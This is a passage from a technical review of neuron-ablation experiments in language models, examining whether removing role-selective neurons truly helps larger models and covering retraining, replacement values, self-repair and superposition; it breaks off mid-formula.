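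The missing random control for the custom models would help settle this, though a single random set might not be enough. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated a random ablation of attention heads with eight more random selections. In OLMoE 1B-7B, an open model, the results had a standard deviation of 3.5 points and a range of about 12 points.

### Fading in GPT-2 and Pythia

The results for GPT-2 and Pythia are much more reliable because they come from five runs each. If the runs vary roughly normally, we can use the published standard deviations to calculate 95% intervals for the average effect.

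| Model | Δ for Agent neurons | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | −9.4 | −12.0 to −6.8 |
| GPT-2 355M | −0.8 | −1.7 to +0.1 |
| Pythia 70M | −8.3 | −9.9 to −6.7 |
| Pythia 160M | −1.5 | −2.9 to −0.1 |
| Pythia 410M | +0.5 | −1.4 to +2.4 |

Both families clearly show attenuation, meaning that the effect shrinks towards zero. A reversal would require a reliable loss at one size and a reliable gain at another, and neither family shows both. The interval for Pythia 410M includes small losses and small gains, but nothing close to the 14.4-point effect in the largest custom model.

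The difference between a fading effect and a gain matters because fading has simpler explanations, such as redundancy or the removal of a smaller share of the relevant components in the larger models. A gain could mean that the neurons were hurting performance, or that removing them made the later fine-tuning work better.

The intervals capture only the variation across five seeds in the question-answering part that Griffiths and Musolesi trained on top of each model. The model underneath stays the same. A Pythia model trained from a different starting point might have Agent neurons that matter more or less. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, notes that researchers who find a mechanism in the smallest GPT-2 typically don't know whether it exists in the next larger one or in another training run.

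*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides nine further versions of each Pythia model from 14 to 410 million parameters, trained with different initial weights and the training text in a different order. Average accuracy was generally consistent across versions of the same size, which is encouraging for the replications. However, the versions agreed only moderately on individual answers, and two of the 410-million-parameter runs were outliers. This matters because the Pythia 410M result comes from a single model. Repeating the Agent ablation on all ten versions at 70, 160 and 410 million parameters would show how much the fading varies between models.

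### The shrinking share of removed neurons

Part of the fading could come from how Griffiths and Musolesi chose the neurons. They took at most 20 per layer in every model, but larger models have wider layers. The hidden layer of an MLP block has 512 neurons in the smallest custom model and 3,072 in the largest, so the maximum share falls by a factor of six:

| Custom model | MLP neurons per layer | Largest share removed |
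|---|---|---|
| 0.4M | 512 | 20 ÷ 512 = 3.9% |
| 3.2M | 1,024 | 20 ÷ 1,024 = 2.0% |
| 18.9M | 2,048 | 20 ÷ 2,048 = 1.0% |
| 56.7M | 3,072 | 20 ÷ 3,072 = 0.65% |

These are upper limits, because the 20 places are shared among all the roles. If a larger model spreads its information about Agents over more neurons, a fixed number of them will contain less of it, and removing them will do less damage. Similarly, the first two principal components of the final layer's activations explain 19.2% of the variation in the smallest model but only 7.3% in the largest.

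An intervention of fixed strength can create a false trend with model size. Wu and colleagues studied steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to push a model towards a concept such as Paris. With a fixed steering coefficient, the effect appeared to grow steadily across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the vector's magnitude ranged from 12% to 27% of the stream's, depending on the model. After they scaled the vector to each model and chose its strength and layer on separate examples, they found no significant trend, although a moderate rise remained possible.

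Removing a smaller share of the neurons can explain a smaller loss but not a gain, and it doesn't seem to explain all of the fading either. If Griffiths and Musolesi used the same limit for the replications, the maximum share in GPT-2 fell by only a quarter (0.65% to 0.49%) between the two sizes, while the Agent effect fell by more than nine-tenths. The Time effect grew between the same two sizes. A small share can also matter a great deal if the neurons are well chosen, like the 1.1% in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*.

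### Choosing neurons by the information they contain

Choosing the right neurons is a separate problem, since the neurons that contain role information are not always the ones the model uses. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed how much the two groups can differ. They used multilingual BERT, an older language model that represents each word by 768 numbers at every layer. (They call these numbers neurons, although they belong to the residual stream and not to the hidden layer of an MLP block.) They ranked the 768 by how much information each carried about a grammatical property such as gender or tense, then changed the top-ranked ones to see how this affected the model's predictions.

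In most cases, Antverg and Belinkov could set about 400 of the 768 numbers in an early layer to zero, or 200 to 300 in later layers, without affecting the output. In some cases, zeroing the lowest-ranked numbers changed the intended property more than zeroing the highest-ranked ones. The ranking that gave a classifier the most informative small sets was the worst of the three for identifying numbers that the model used.

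Shifting neurons' values can have a much larger effect than zeroing them. For Spanish gender, Antverg and Belinkov shifted 50 top-ranked neurons towards the values typical of the opposite gender. The model then predicted the right word in the wrong gender in 37% of cases. Zeroing the same 50 neurons never did this, and it caused errors of any kind in only 1% of cases. A weak effect from zeroing can therefore mean that it was the wrong test, and the model may still use the information.

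This warning applies most directly to the larger models. The small effects in GPT-2 355M and Pythia 410M could mean Agent neurons have become less important, or that the ranking missed the ones that matter. The custom experiment has a further weakness because Griffiths and Musolesi chose the neurons and tested the models on examples from the same validation set. In one of Wu and colleagues' models, the neurons most selective for a concept were only about a third as selective on new examples. A larger model has more neurons to choose from, so more of them look selective by chance.

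Selectivity does sometimes predict the effect of ablation. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) looked for neurons in GPT-2 that distinguish the senses of ambiguous words, such as the financial and river senses of "bank". The intact model picked the right sense 73% of the time. Removing the selective neurons lowered accuracy by eight points, compared with less than one point for neurons with no preference.

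The smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models show the same contrast between Agent neurons and random ones, so the ranking did find neurons that these models use. In larger models the contrast shrinks by about nine points in each family, which is several times the variation between seeds. Different organisations trained the two families on different text. These results are good evidence that larger models depend less on the Agent neurons this method selects. The evidence that such neurons become harmful consists of only 15 questions in one fine-tuning run.

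## Removing neurons before or after further training

The 14.4-point gain came from removing neurons and then fine-tuning the model. In the GPT-2 and Pythia replications, Griffiths and Musolesi trained first and removed neurons afterwards. They call the two procedures retrain ablation and no-retrain ablation:

retrain Δ = score(remove, then train) − score(train)

no-retrain Δ = score(train, then remove) − score(train)

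Retrain ablation tests whether a model needs the neurons to learn the task, while no-retrain ablation tests whether a finished model uses them. If the remaining neurons can learn to do the same job, retrain Δ will be near zero, even if the intact model would have relied on the removed neurons.

A positive Δ after no-retrain ablation means that the finished model scores higher with the neurons switched off, while after retrain ablation it means only that training went better from the altered starting point. The replications therefore don't test the claim that removing Agent neurons before fine-tuning helps larger models.

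Griffiths and Musolesi compare the signs of the effects across model families, not their sizes. But the choice of procedure can change the sign as well as the size. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, to find the names of people, places and organisations. They then removed the half of each model's neurons that responded most distinctively to location names, and trained the models again. The table gives F1 on all names, averaged over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

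| Model and neurons removed | Before | Just after removal | 2 epochs later | 8 epochs later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, location | 93.7 | 3.4 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| DistilGPT2, location | 43.4 | 38.5 | 45.4 | 50.7 |
| DistilGPT2, random | 44.3 | 21.9 | 33.0 | 45.3 |

Removing the location neurons from DistilGPT2 immediately lowered its score by 4.9 points, but after retraining the model scored 7.3 points higher than it had originally. The extra training could account for the whole gain, so the higher score does not establish that the neurons had been harmful. The original models had only three epochs of fine-tuning, and Lo and colleagues did not train an intact model for eight more.

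The simplest way to compare the procedures would be to run both on the same model. Griffiths and Musolesi would only need to zero the Agent neurons in the fine-tuned 56.7-million-parameter model and test it again. An improvement would be much better evidence that the neurons interfere.

### The case for retraining

Retraining has the advantage of separating the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues showed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), using an image classifier that was 76.68% accurate on ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant colour, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike the training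 data, not because the remaining pixels held too little information.

They also built an artificial dataset with 16 input features, of which only four were informative. When they removed the uninformative features first, a model that wasn't retrained quickly lost accuracy, which made useless features look important. A retrained model kept its accuracy until they began removing the informative ones.

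The main objection to retraining is that it produces a different model. Hooker and colleagues concede this, but argue that a fall in accuracy after retraining still makes it very likely that the original model found the removed inputs informative. They add that unchanged accuracy can mean the inputs were uninformative or redundant. They don't discuss a rise in accuracy, so their defence doesn't help to interpret one.

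*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) describes a further problem with the pixel test. The retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue to the answer. This shouldn't affect Griffiths and Musolesi's experiment, because they removed the same neurons for every question, so the positions of the missing neurons carry no information about the answer.

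### What fine-tuning does to a zeroed neuron

Setting a neuron's weights to zero before training doesn't necessarily remove it, because training can change those weights again. For a single neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights u, the MLP block's calculation on the stream vector h reduces to

z = w·h + b, a = φ(z)

and the neuron adds a × u to the stream. Training adjusts each weight using the gradient of the error L, which measures how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. If g is the gradient with respect to the block's output, the chain rule gives

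∂L/∂u = a g

∂L/∂w = (g·u) φ′(z) h

∂L/∂b = (g·u) φ′(z)

A weight with a zero gradient doesn't change. For GELU, the activation function in these models, φ(0) = 0 but the slope φ′(0) is 1/2, so a neuron with an input of zero can still learn. Whether it does depends on which weights start at zero.

| Set to zero | Activation at the start | What changes first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weights only | Same as before | Outgoing weights | Can revive |
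| Incoming weights only | Constant φ(b) | All the neuron's weights | Can revive |
| Incoming weights and bias | 0 | Incoming weights and bias | Can revive |
| Incoming and outgoing weights, but not bias | Constant φ(b) | Outgoing weights, then the rest | Can revive |
| All three | 0 | Nothing | Stays dead |

In the last row, a and u are both zero, so every gradient is zero. Weight decay can't reactivate the neuron either, because it only shrinks weights towards zero. The other way to keep a neuron dead is to use a mask that forces its activation to zero at every training step.

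Griffiths and Musolesi don't specify which of a neuron's weights they set to zero, whether these included the bias, or whether a mask held the neurons at zero afterwards. Their code, which they offer on request, should show this.

Any revival of the removed neurons would probably be slow. The two larger models were fine-tuned using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001, at which AdamW typically moves a weight by no more than about 0.00001 per step. A weight would need about 2,000 steps in the same direction to grow from zero to 0.02, a typical starting size in GPT-2-style models.

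If the neurons did revive, the procedure partially re-initialised them rather than removing them. If only the outgoing weights were zero, the neurons would still fire on Agents, but fine-tuning would rebuild their effect on later layers from scratch, for answering questions rather than predicting text. The higher score could then come from Agent neurons that had become more useful. Removing them again after fine-tuning would test this, since the score should fall if they now help.

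### Gains without harmful neurons

Even if the neurons stayed dead, removing them before training could improve the result without their having been harmful. Engineers have long made networks smaller by removing weights, which is called pruning, and have often found that the smaller network did slightly better on new examples. The traditional explanation is that a smaller network is less able to memorise chance patterns in its training data. Anything that discourages such memorising is called regularisation.

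*Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) offers some theoretical support for this. It analyses networks pruned before any training and finds that, up to a threshold, the guarantee on performance with new examples improves as more of the network is pruned. With too much pruning, the network can still memorise its training data but does no better than guessing on new examples. However, Griffiths and Musolesi removed neurons from models that had already learned a great deal, so the theory does not directly cover their case.

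Experiments on image classifiers suggest that the smaller size of a pruned network only partly explains why pruning can help. In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) studied a common method that alternates between removing the smallest weights and retraining. They repeated all the retraining without removing any weights. On standard datasets, the full-sized networks did as well as the best pruned ones or better, so the benefit came from the extra training.

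The removal itself mattered when some of the training labels were wrong. Pruning a network called VGG-16 improved its accuracy by 5.2 points when 15% of the labels were randomised, and by 34.6 points when 60% were. The pruned networks fitted the wrong labels less closely. Extra training alone did worse than pruning in nine of the 13 tests with noisy labels.

Extra training is a less likely explanation for the Agent result, because Griffiths and Musolesi also fine-tuned the intact model. It is still possible because their fine-tuning stops after eight epochs without improvement, so two runs can differ in length. The reduction in size also seems unlikely to matter much, because they removed at most 0.65% of the MLP neurons in each layer of the largest model.

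A third possibility is that the disruption helps. Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, measured how much accuracy a network lost immediately after each round of pruning:

instability = (accuracy before − accuracy just after) ÷ accuracy before

Among several methods of pruning the image classifier VGG11, the less stable ones, which reduced accuracy more immediately after pruning, led to higher final accuracy. The correlation between stability and final accuracy was −0.73. In some settings, removing the largest filters (groups of weights that detect a pattern) gave a better final network than removing the smallest, although it did more damage at first. Bartoldson and colleagues compare pruning to adding noise during training, which forces the rest of the network to become more robust. The benefit disappeared when the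 disruption was too great.

They also tested whether the removal had to be permanent. They set filters to zero, held them there for 50 training batches and then let them learn again. The final accuracy was very similar to that of permanent pruning, although the benefit depended on keeping the filters at zero for long enough. This is the closest experiment to reviving the Agent neurons.

If the same thing happens in language models, removing *useful* Agent neurons before fine-tuning could raise the final score. The evidence is indirect, since Bartoldson and colleagues pruned image classifiers repeatedly during training and removed over 40% of their parameters. But removing a few neurons can also disrupt a model a lot, as the 9.4-point loss in the smallest GPT-2 shows.

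### The value that replaces a neuron

Ablation without retraining avoids these problems, but its results depend more on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Retraining lets the remaining weights adapt to that value. Without it, a poorly chosen value can cause damage beyond the loss of the neuron.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this damage spoofing, because the new value can give later layers misleading information. They distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information the component carried. Suppose a classifier relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. If that information is deleted, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50%. If the component instead receives its value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label.

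To minimise spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[D(intact predictions, predictions with the component fixed at a)]

Here D measures the difference between two sets of predictions and E is an average over inputs. They tested each attention head and MLP block of the smallest GPT-2 on sentences like the "Mary and John" example. Average damage was 0.0584 with zeros, 0.0559 with resampled values, 0.0405 with means and 0.0035 with the optimal constants. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation. Most of the apparent importance of these components under zero ablation was therefore spoofing.

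Li and Janson measured how far the predictions moved from those of the intact model, so their results show the size of an ablation's effect but not whether it improved the model. They removed whole heads and blocks, and the proportions could be different for single neurons.

The best replacement value also varies with the model and the amount removed. Pochinkov and colleagues tried a fourth option, peak ablation, which sets each removed neuron to its most common activation. In RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, removing half of the attention neurons lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 52.6% with peak values, 51.1% with means and 48.7% with zeros. When they removed 90%, the order reversed, and accuracy fell to 6.4% with peak values, 10.5% with means and 11.2% with zeros.

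Neither set of experiments found a change of sign, but simple arithmetic shows how one could occur. Suppose a neuron adds c to the logit difference for each unit of activation, and ignore any reaction from later layers. Replacing its activation a with r changes the logit difference by

Δ = c(r − a)

A neuron with c = −0.5 might have a mean activation of 2 overall but only 1 on Agents. On an Agent question, replacing 1 with 0 raises the logit difference by 0.5, while replacing 1 with the mean of 2 lowers it by 0.5. The neuron therefore looks harmful under zero ablation but helpful under mean ablation. Griffiths and Musolesi's selection method can pick neurons like this.

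Repeating the GPT-2 and Pythia tests with means and optimal constants as replacements would therefore be useful. This matters most for Pythia 410M, where the measured effect is so close to zero that a different replacement could easily change its sign.

### A control with random neurons

The most useful missing experiment is to remove equal numbers of random neurons from each layer of the largest custom model, then fine-tune it exactly as before. If this also raises the Agent score by about 14 points, the gain does not depend on the neurons' selectivity for Agents. If only removing the Agent neurons raises the score, the choice of neurons matters.

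Each condition would need several runs, with a new random selection each time. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points at the usual 5% threshold, the approximate number of runs per condition is

n ≈ 15.7 × (σ ÷ δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of single runs. If σ is 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs. A 14.4-point difference would take only two by this formula, but two runs are too few to estimate σ, so four or five would be more sensible.

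The compute required seems manageable. Griffiths and Musolesi estimate that fine-tuning the largest model takes about ten GPU hours, so five runs each with the model intact, with Agent neurons removed and with random neurons removed would take about 150, compared with about 390 for pre-training it.

Random neurons may not be a sufficient control for the disruption explanation, because removing them had almost no immediate effect in GPT-2 and Pythia. A second comparison set should therefore contain neurons that are not selective for Agents but whose removal does as much immediate damage as removing the Agent-selective neurons. A mask should hold all the removed neurons at zero during fine-tuning. If removing the Agent-selective neurons still produced a larger gain than removing either comparison set, neither ordinary regularisation nor the revival of zeroed neurons would be a good explanation.

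## Redundancy and self-repair

One of Griffiths and Musolesi's explanations for the Agent result is that larger models develop redundant representations. Redundancy means that more than one component can supply the same useful signal, so losing one does little harm.

### What redundancy predicts

Suppose a model scores 0.8 on a task with both components A and B, 0.8 with either one alone, and 0.3 with neither.

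| Removed | Score | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | |
| A | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Removing either component alone has no effect, but removing both lowers performance by 0.5. No removal gives a positive Δ, because a spare copy can at most reduce the damage from a removal to zero.

The interaction between two components measures how far their joint effect departs from the sum of their separate effects:

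I(A, B) = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

Here the interaction is −0.5 − 0 − 0 = −0.5. A negative interaction means that removing both components does more harm than the two separate removals added together, as happens when each can compensate for the loss of the other. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports this effect in transformers trained on simple tasks such as reversing and sorting sequences. Removing a group of early-layer components together did 14 times the damage predicted from the individual removals.

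Some papers use "redundancy" for the opposite pattern, in which joint harm is less than the sum. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. He removed features (directions in the residual stream that often have a biological meaning) singly and in combination, and calculated

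ratio = |effect of removing all| ÷ sum of |effects of removing each|

A ratio of 1 means that removing features together has the same effect as the sum of removing each one alone. In a companion study, the median ratio was 0.74 for 20 pairs of features, and the average was 0.59 for sets of three from the same biological pathway. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but "overlapping effects" is a clearer name, because removing a single feature still had a measurable effect. Backup redundancy gives a ratio above 1.

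Two components can have overlapping effects without either being a spare copy of the other. If A passes a signal to B and B passes it to the output, removing either one might reduce performance by 0.5, and removing both would also reduce it by 0.5. The ratio is then 0.5 and the interaction is +0.5, although both components are essential. Some of Kendiukhov's features could form chains like this, since each set of three combined features from layers 0, 5 and 11.

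Backup redundancy could explain why removing the Agent neurons has almost no effect in GPT-2 355M. Overlapping effects could not, because removing these neurons alone would then still do harm.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known backups are attention heads in the smallest GPT-2. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced how this model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", so researchers call the task indirect object identification. The paper attributed most of the model's performance on the task to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

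The intact model favoured the right name by an average logit difference of 3.56. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the name movers with averages, they were surprised that the difference fell by only 5%. They then identified the heads with the most direct influence on the damaged model's output and named the top eight "backup name movers". Four of these closely resembled the original name movers. The others resembled them less, and one attended more to the wrong name.

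Backups are hard to find in an intact model, because removing a completely inactive backup has no more effect than removing an irrelevant component. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore use two rounds of ablation. They remove each candidate once from the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. With a single main component A and a candidate B, the growth in effect on a score is exactly the interaction:

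[Δ(A and B) − Δ(A)] − Δ(B) = I(A, B)

The part in brackets is the effect of removing B once A has gone. (Gong and colleagues actually measure the size of the change in the model's whole output distribution.)

In the smallest GPT-2, their method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, no better than guessing. The growth therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

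Gong and colleagues also measured the repair. On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held those backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This further drop is the best evidence that the backups' response sustains the answer, since a component could become more active without affecting the answer. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

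The method is much less precise elsewhere. Gong and colleagues compared its rankings with measured repair in 12 further tests, covering four groups of heads. The agreement was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a much larger model, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B. They used 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

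One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds directly to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt. In most cases the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because replacing the output also disturbs later layers.

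McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to two responses later in the model. In the examples they examined, another attention layer contributed more after the ablation, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks normally lower the predicted token's logit, which the paper calls erasure, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. Compensation was quite predictable at some depths, such as layer 23 of 32, where the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation. But at every layer past the 13th, compensation rose by less than one logit for each logit of direct effect, so the repair was incomplete on average.

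Their result also weakened an early explanation for backups. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random activations, which discourages a network from relying on any single part. DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it, although dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2.

### Repair after removing a single head

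Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead removed one attention head at a time and used general text, including a million tokens from the data used to train Pythia 1B. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and Δdirect is the change in the head's own contribution to it. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

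Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair. The repair was usually partial, and it varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's lost contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

Some of this repair has nothing to do with backups. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. S then falls to a lower value S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more:

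Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect

Suppose the original logit is 15 and the removed head contributed 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling restores more than half of the lost 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.05, the logit rises by about 0.2, even though the removed head had been increasing it.

Rushing and Nanda saw such rises when they zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia 160M, where repair could come only from rescaling. Across models, they estimated that rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as rough.

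Rescaling also magnifies the competing logits, so it does little to change which token ranks first. In the Agent test, however, the model compares scores for different positions in the sentence, and each position has its own S, so rescaling could change which span the model picks.

A small number of neurons in the last MLP block also contributed to the repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama 7B, they examined tokens where the head had a large direct effect. In over 40% of these cases, the neuron that did the most repair, out of 11,008 in the block, made up for at least 10% of that effect.

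The neurons responsible changed with the prompt. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens tested. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

### Revisions in 2026

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They studied four models that judge whether statements are true or false, and varied the strength of an important signal instead of deleting it. For 68 of the 81 later components they tested, the contribution changed in a roughly straight line as the signal weakened. An emergency backup should instead stay inactive until the signal is weak enough, then respond suddenly. The researchers therefore attribute self-repair to the release of opposition already present in the intact model.

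They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because reversing a signal, unlike deleting it, need not make the residual stream smaller. Gong and colleagues likewise found that rescaling doesn't account for the backups in GPT-2. When they held S fixed, their method's accuracy in identifying the backups rose from 94% to 98%.

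"Backup" may therefore be a misleading name for some of these heads. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant, but they measured the eight heads contributing 0.57 to the logit difference before any ablation. That fits better with Ahmad and colleagues' account, in which ablation changes the balance between components that are already active. But their evidence comes mainly from one task, and 13 of the 81 components did not clearly follow the pattern.

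### Compensation that exceeds the loss

Self-repair can produce a gain if it overshoots. The effect of an ablation is

Δ = repair − loss

where the loss is the removed components' direct contribution and the repair is the net change in everything else. Perfect redundancy makes the two equal, so Δ is zero. A gain requires the repair to exceed the loss.

Gupta and colleagues estimate that, on the "Mary and John" task in Pythia 410M, removing heads that together contributed 0.5 logits triggered about 0.55 logits of repair, leaving the logit difference 0.05 higher than before.

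A large average overshoot would be surprising, because it would mean the model could answer better by another route but doesn't normally use it, and training should favour the better route. Overshoots on individual tokens are less surprising, since a route that is worse on average can still be better in particular cases. A model could also overshoot consistently if it was not trained for the task or if its training ended too early. The largest custom model in the Agent experiment was still improving when training stopped.

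To show that overshoot causes a gain, researchers would first need to establish that the removed neurons help the intact model. If the neurons' net effect is to favour wrong answers, removing them could improve the score without any repair. Researchers would then remove the neurons while holding all the later components at their original outputs, which should lower the score. If the score rises above its original value once the later components can respond, the gain comes from compensation. Repeating the test with only S held fixed would show how much of the gain comes from rescaling.

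A logit difference would suit this test better than F1, which could miss both the initial loss and the repair.

### Redundant Agent neurons

Redundancy is a plausible explanation for the fading effect in GPT-2 and Pythia. The smaller models may depend on the Agent neurons, while the larger ones may have other neurons that can do the same job. But the redundancy would have to be specific to Agents, because the effect of removing Time neurons grew between the two GPT-2 models.

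Griffiths and Musolesi offer weak evidence that role information is more spread out in larger models, but they don't test for backups directly. They removed each attention layer and MLP block separately and counted how many they needed to account for 80% of the total effect on Agent F1. The number rose from 2.3 out of 4 in the smallest custom model to 7.3 out of 16 in the largest. As a share of all components, however, it fell from 58% to 46%, so the effect became slightly more concentrated relative to the size of the model. Removing one component at a time also tends to miss backups.

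They also report that neurons selective for the same role have an average correlation of about 0.24, compared with 0.10 for neurons selective for different roles. A correlation of 0.24 means one neuron's activation explains only about 6% of the variation in the other's. Most of these neurons are therefore not duplicates, and even a high correlation would not show that one could replace the other.

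A second round of ablation would be a much better test. Researchers could remove the Agent neurons from GPT-2 355M, then remove other groups of neurons and see which have a larger effect on Agent questions than before. If there are backups, some groups should matter much more once the Agent neurons are gone. If the original method missed the important neurons, those neurons should matter even with the Agent neurons present. The same test on GPT-2 124M would show whether redundancy increases with size.

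The gain in the largest custom model is much harder to explain. Its correct answers on Agent questions rose from about 10 to 25 out of 104. The Agent neurons can have accounted for at most the original 10, so the repair would have to be at least 2.5 times the loss. It was 1.1 times the loss in Gupta and colleagues' example and about 0.7 times in the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B. These ratios are not strictly comparable, because a small change in logits can change many answers if the alternatives are nearly tied, but the overshoot would still have to be unusually large.

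Self-repair also happens in a model whose weights stay fixed, whereas fine-tuning the custom models could have built a new replacement for the removed neurons. If that replacement worked better than the original neurons, the score would rise even if the pre-trained model had no redundancy.

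## Overlapping features and two kinds of interference

Griffiths and Musolesi propose that the Agent neurons in their larger models had started to interfere with the task. They don't specify a mechanism, and researchers use "interference" for two separate problems. Crosstalk happens in a trained model when one active feature distorts the reading of another because the two share neurons. Gradient interference happens during training, when updates for one task undo what the model has learned for another. Recent work on model size gives little reason to expect either problem to get worse for something as common as Agents.

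### Superposition and crosstalk

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as whether a text is in French or whether a phrase names the doer of an action. There are far more useful features than neurons, so a model can't give each one its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a small network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, which is a pattern of activity across several neurons. This is called superposition.

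Their network compresses a list of feature values, x, into a shorter list, h, and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. If Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, its recovered value is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|Wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features j. This sum is the crosstalk. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but a space with m dimensions has room for only m such directions.

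In one experiment, the network had to store five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions in a pentagon. If the directions have length 1, a fully active feature adds 0.31 (cos 72°) to the reading of each of its two neighbours and −0.81 (cos 144°) to each of the other two. ReLU sets negative readings to zero, and a slightly negative bias b can cancel much of the 0.31. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are fully active, they add 0.62 to its reading, and the network may treat it as present.

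Storing an extra feature is worthwhile if the benefit exceeds the cost of the crosstalk. Over inputs with a single feature active at full strength, the network's total error is

L₁ = Σ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and the right-hand sum covers every pair of different features. The left-hand sum shrinks as the network stores more features, while the right-hand sum grows if their directions overlap positively. Negative overlaps cost nothing here, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) likewise treats positive overlaps as the harmful ones.

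Rare features can share neurons with little harm because they seldom occur together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes alternating interference, where only one of two features is present, from simultaneous interference, where both are. If two independent features each occur on 1% of inputs, exactly one is present on 1.98% of inputs and both on only 0.01%. If each occurs on 20%, the figures are 32% and 4%. Toy networks tolerate a lot of alternating interference but avoid simultaneous interference.

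The toy network gave its most important features their own dimensions and packed the less important ones together. By this reasoning, a language model should represent Agents with fairly little overlap with other features, because Agents are common and useful. The toy network also tended to represent mutually exclusive features in opposite directions, which makes their overlap negative. A phrase is rarely both the Agent and the Time of the same verb, so these two roles could share neurons without much harm.

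Crosstalk need not grow with size either. When the features were equally important and far outnumbered the dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned, so the number of features per dimension stayed the same. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

### Interference during training

Gradient interference depends on how updates for different tasks change the same weights. If a model takes a small training step on task A, the error on task B changes by approximately

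ΔL_B ≈ −η g_A · g_B

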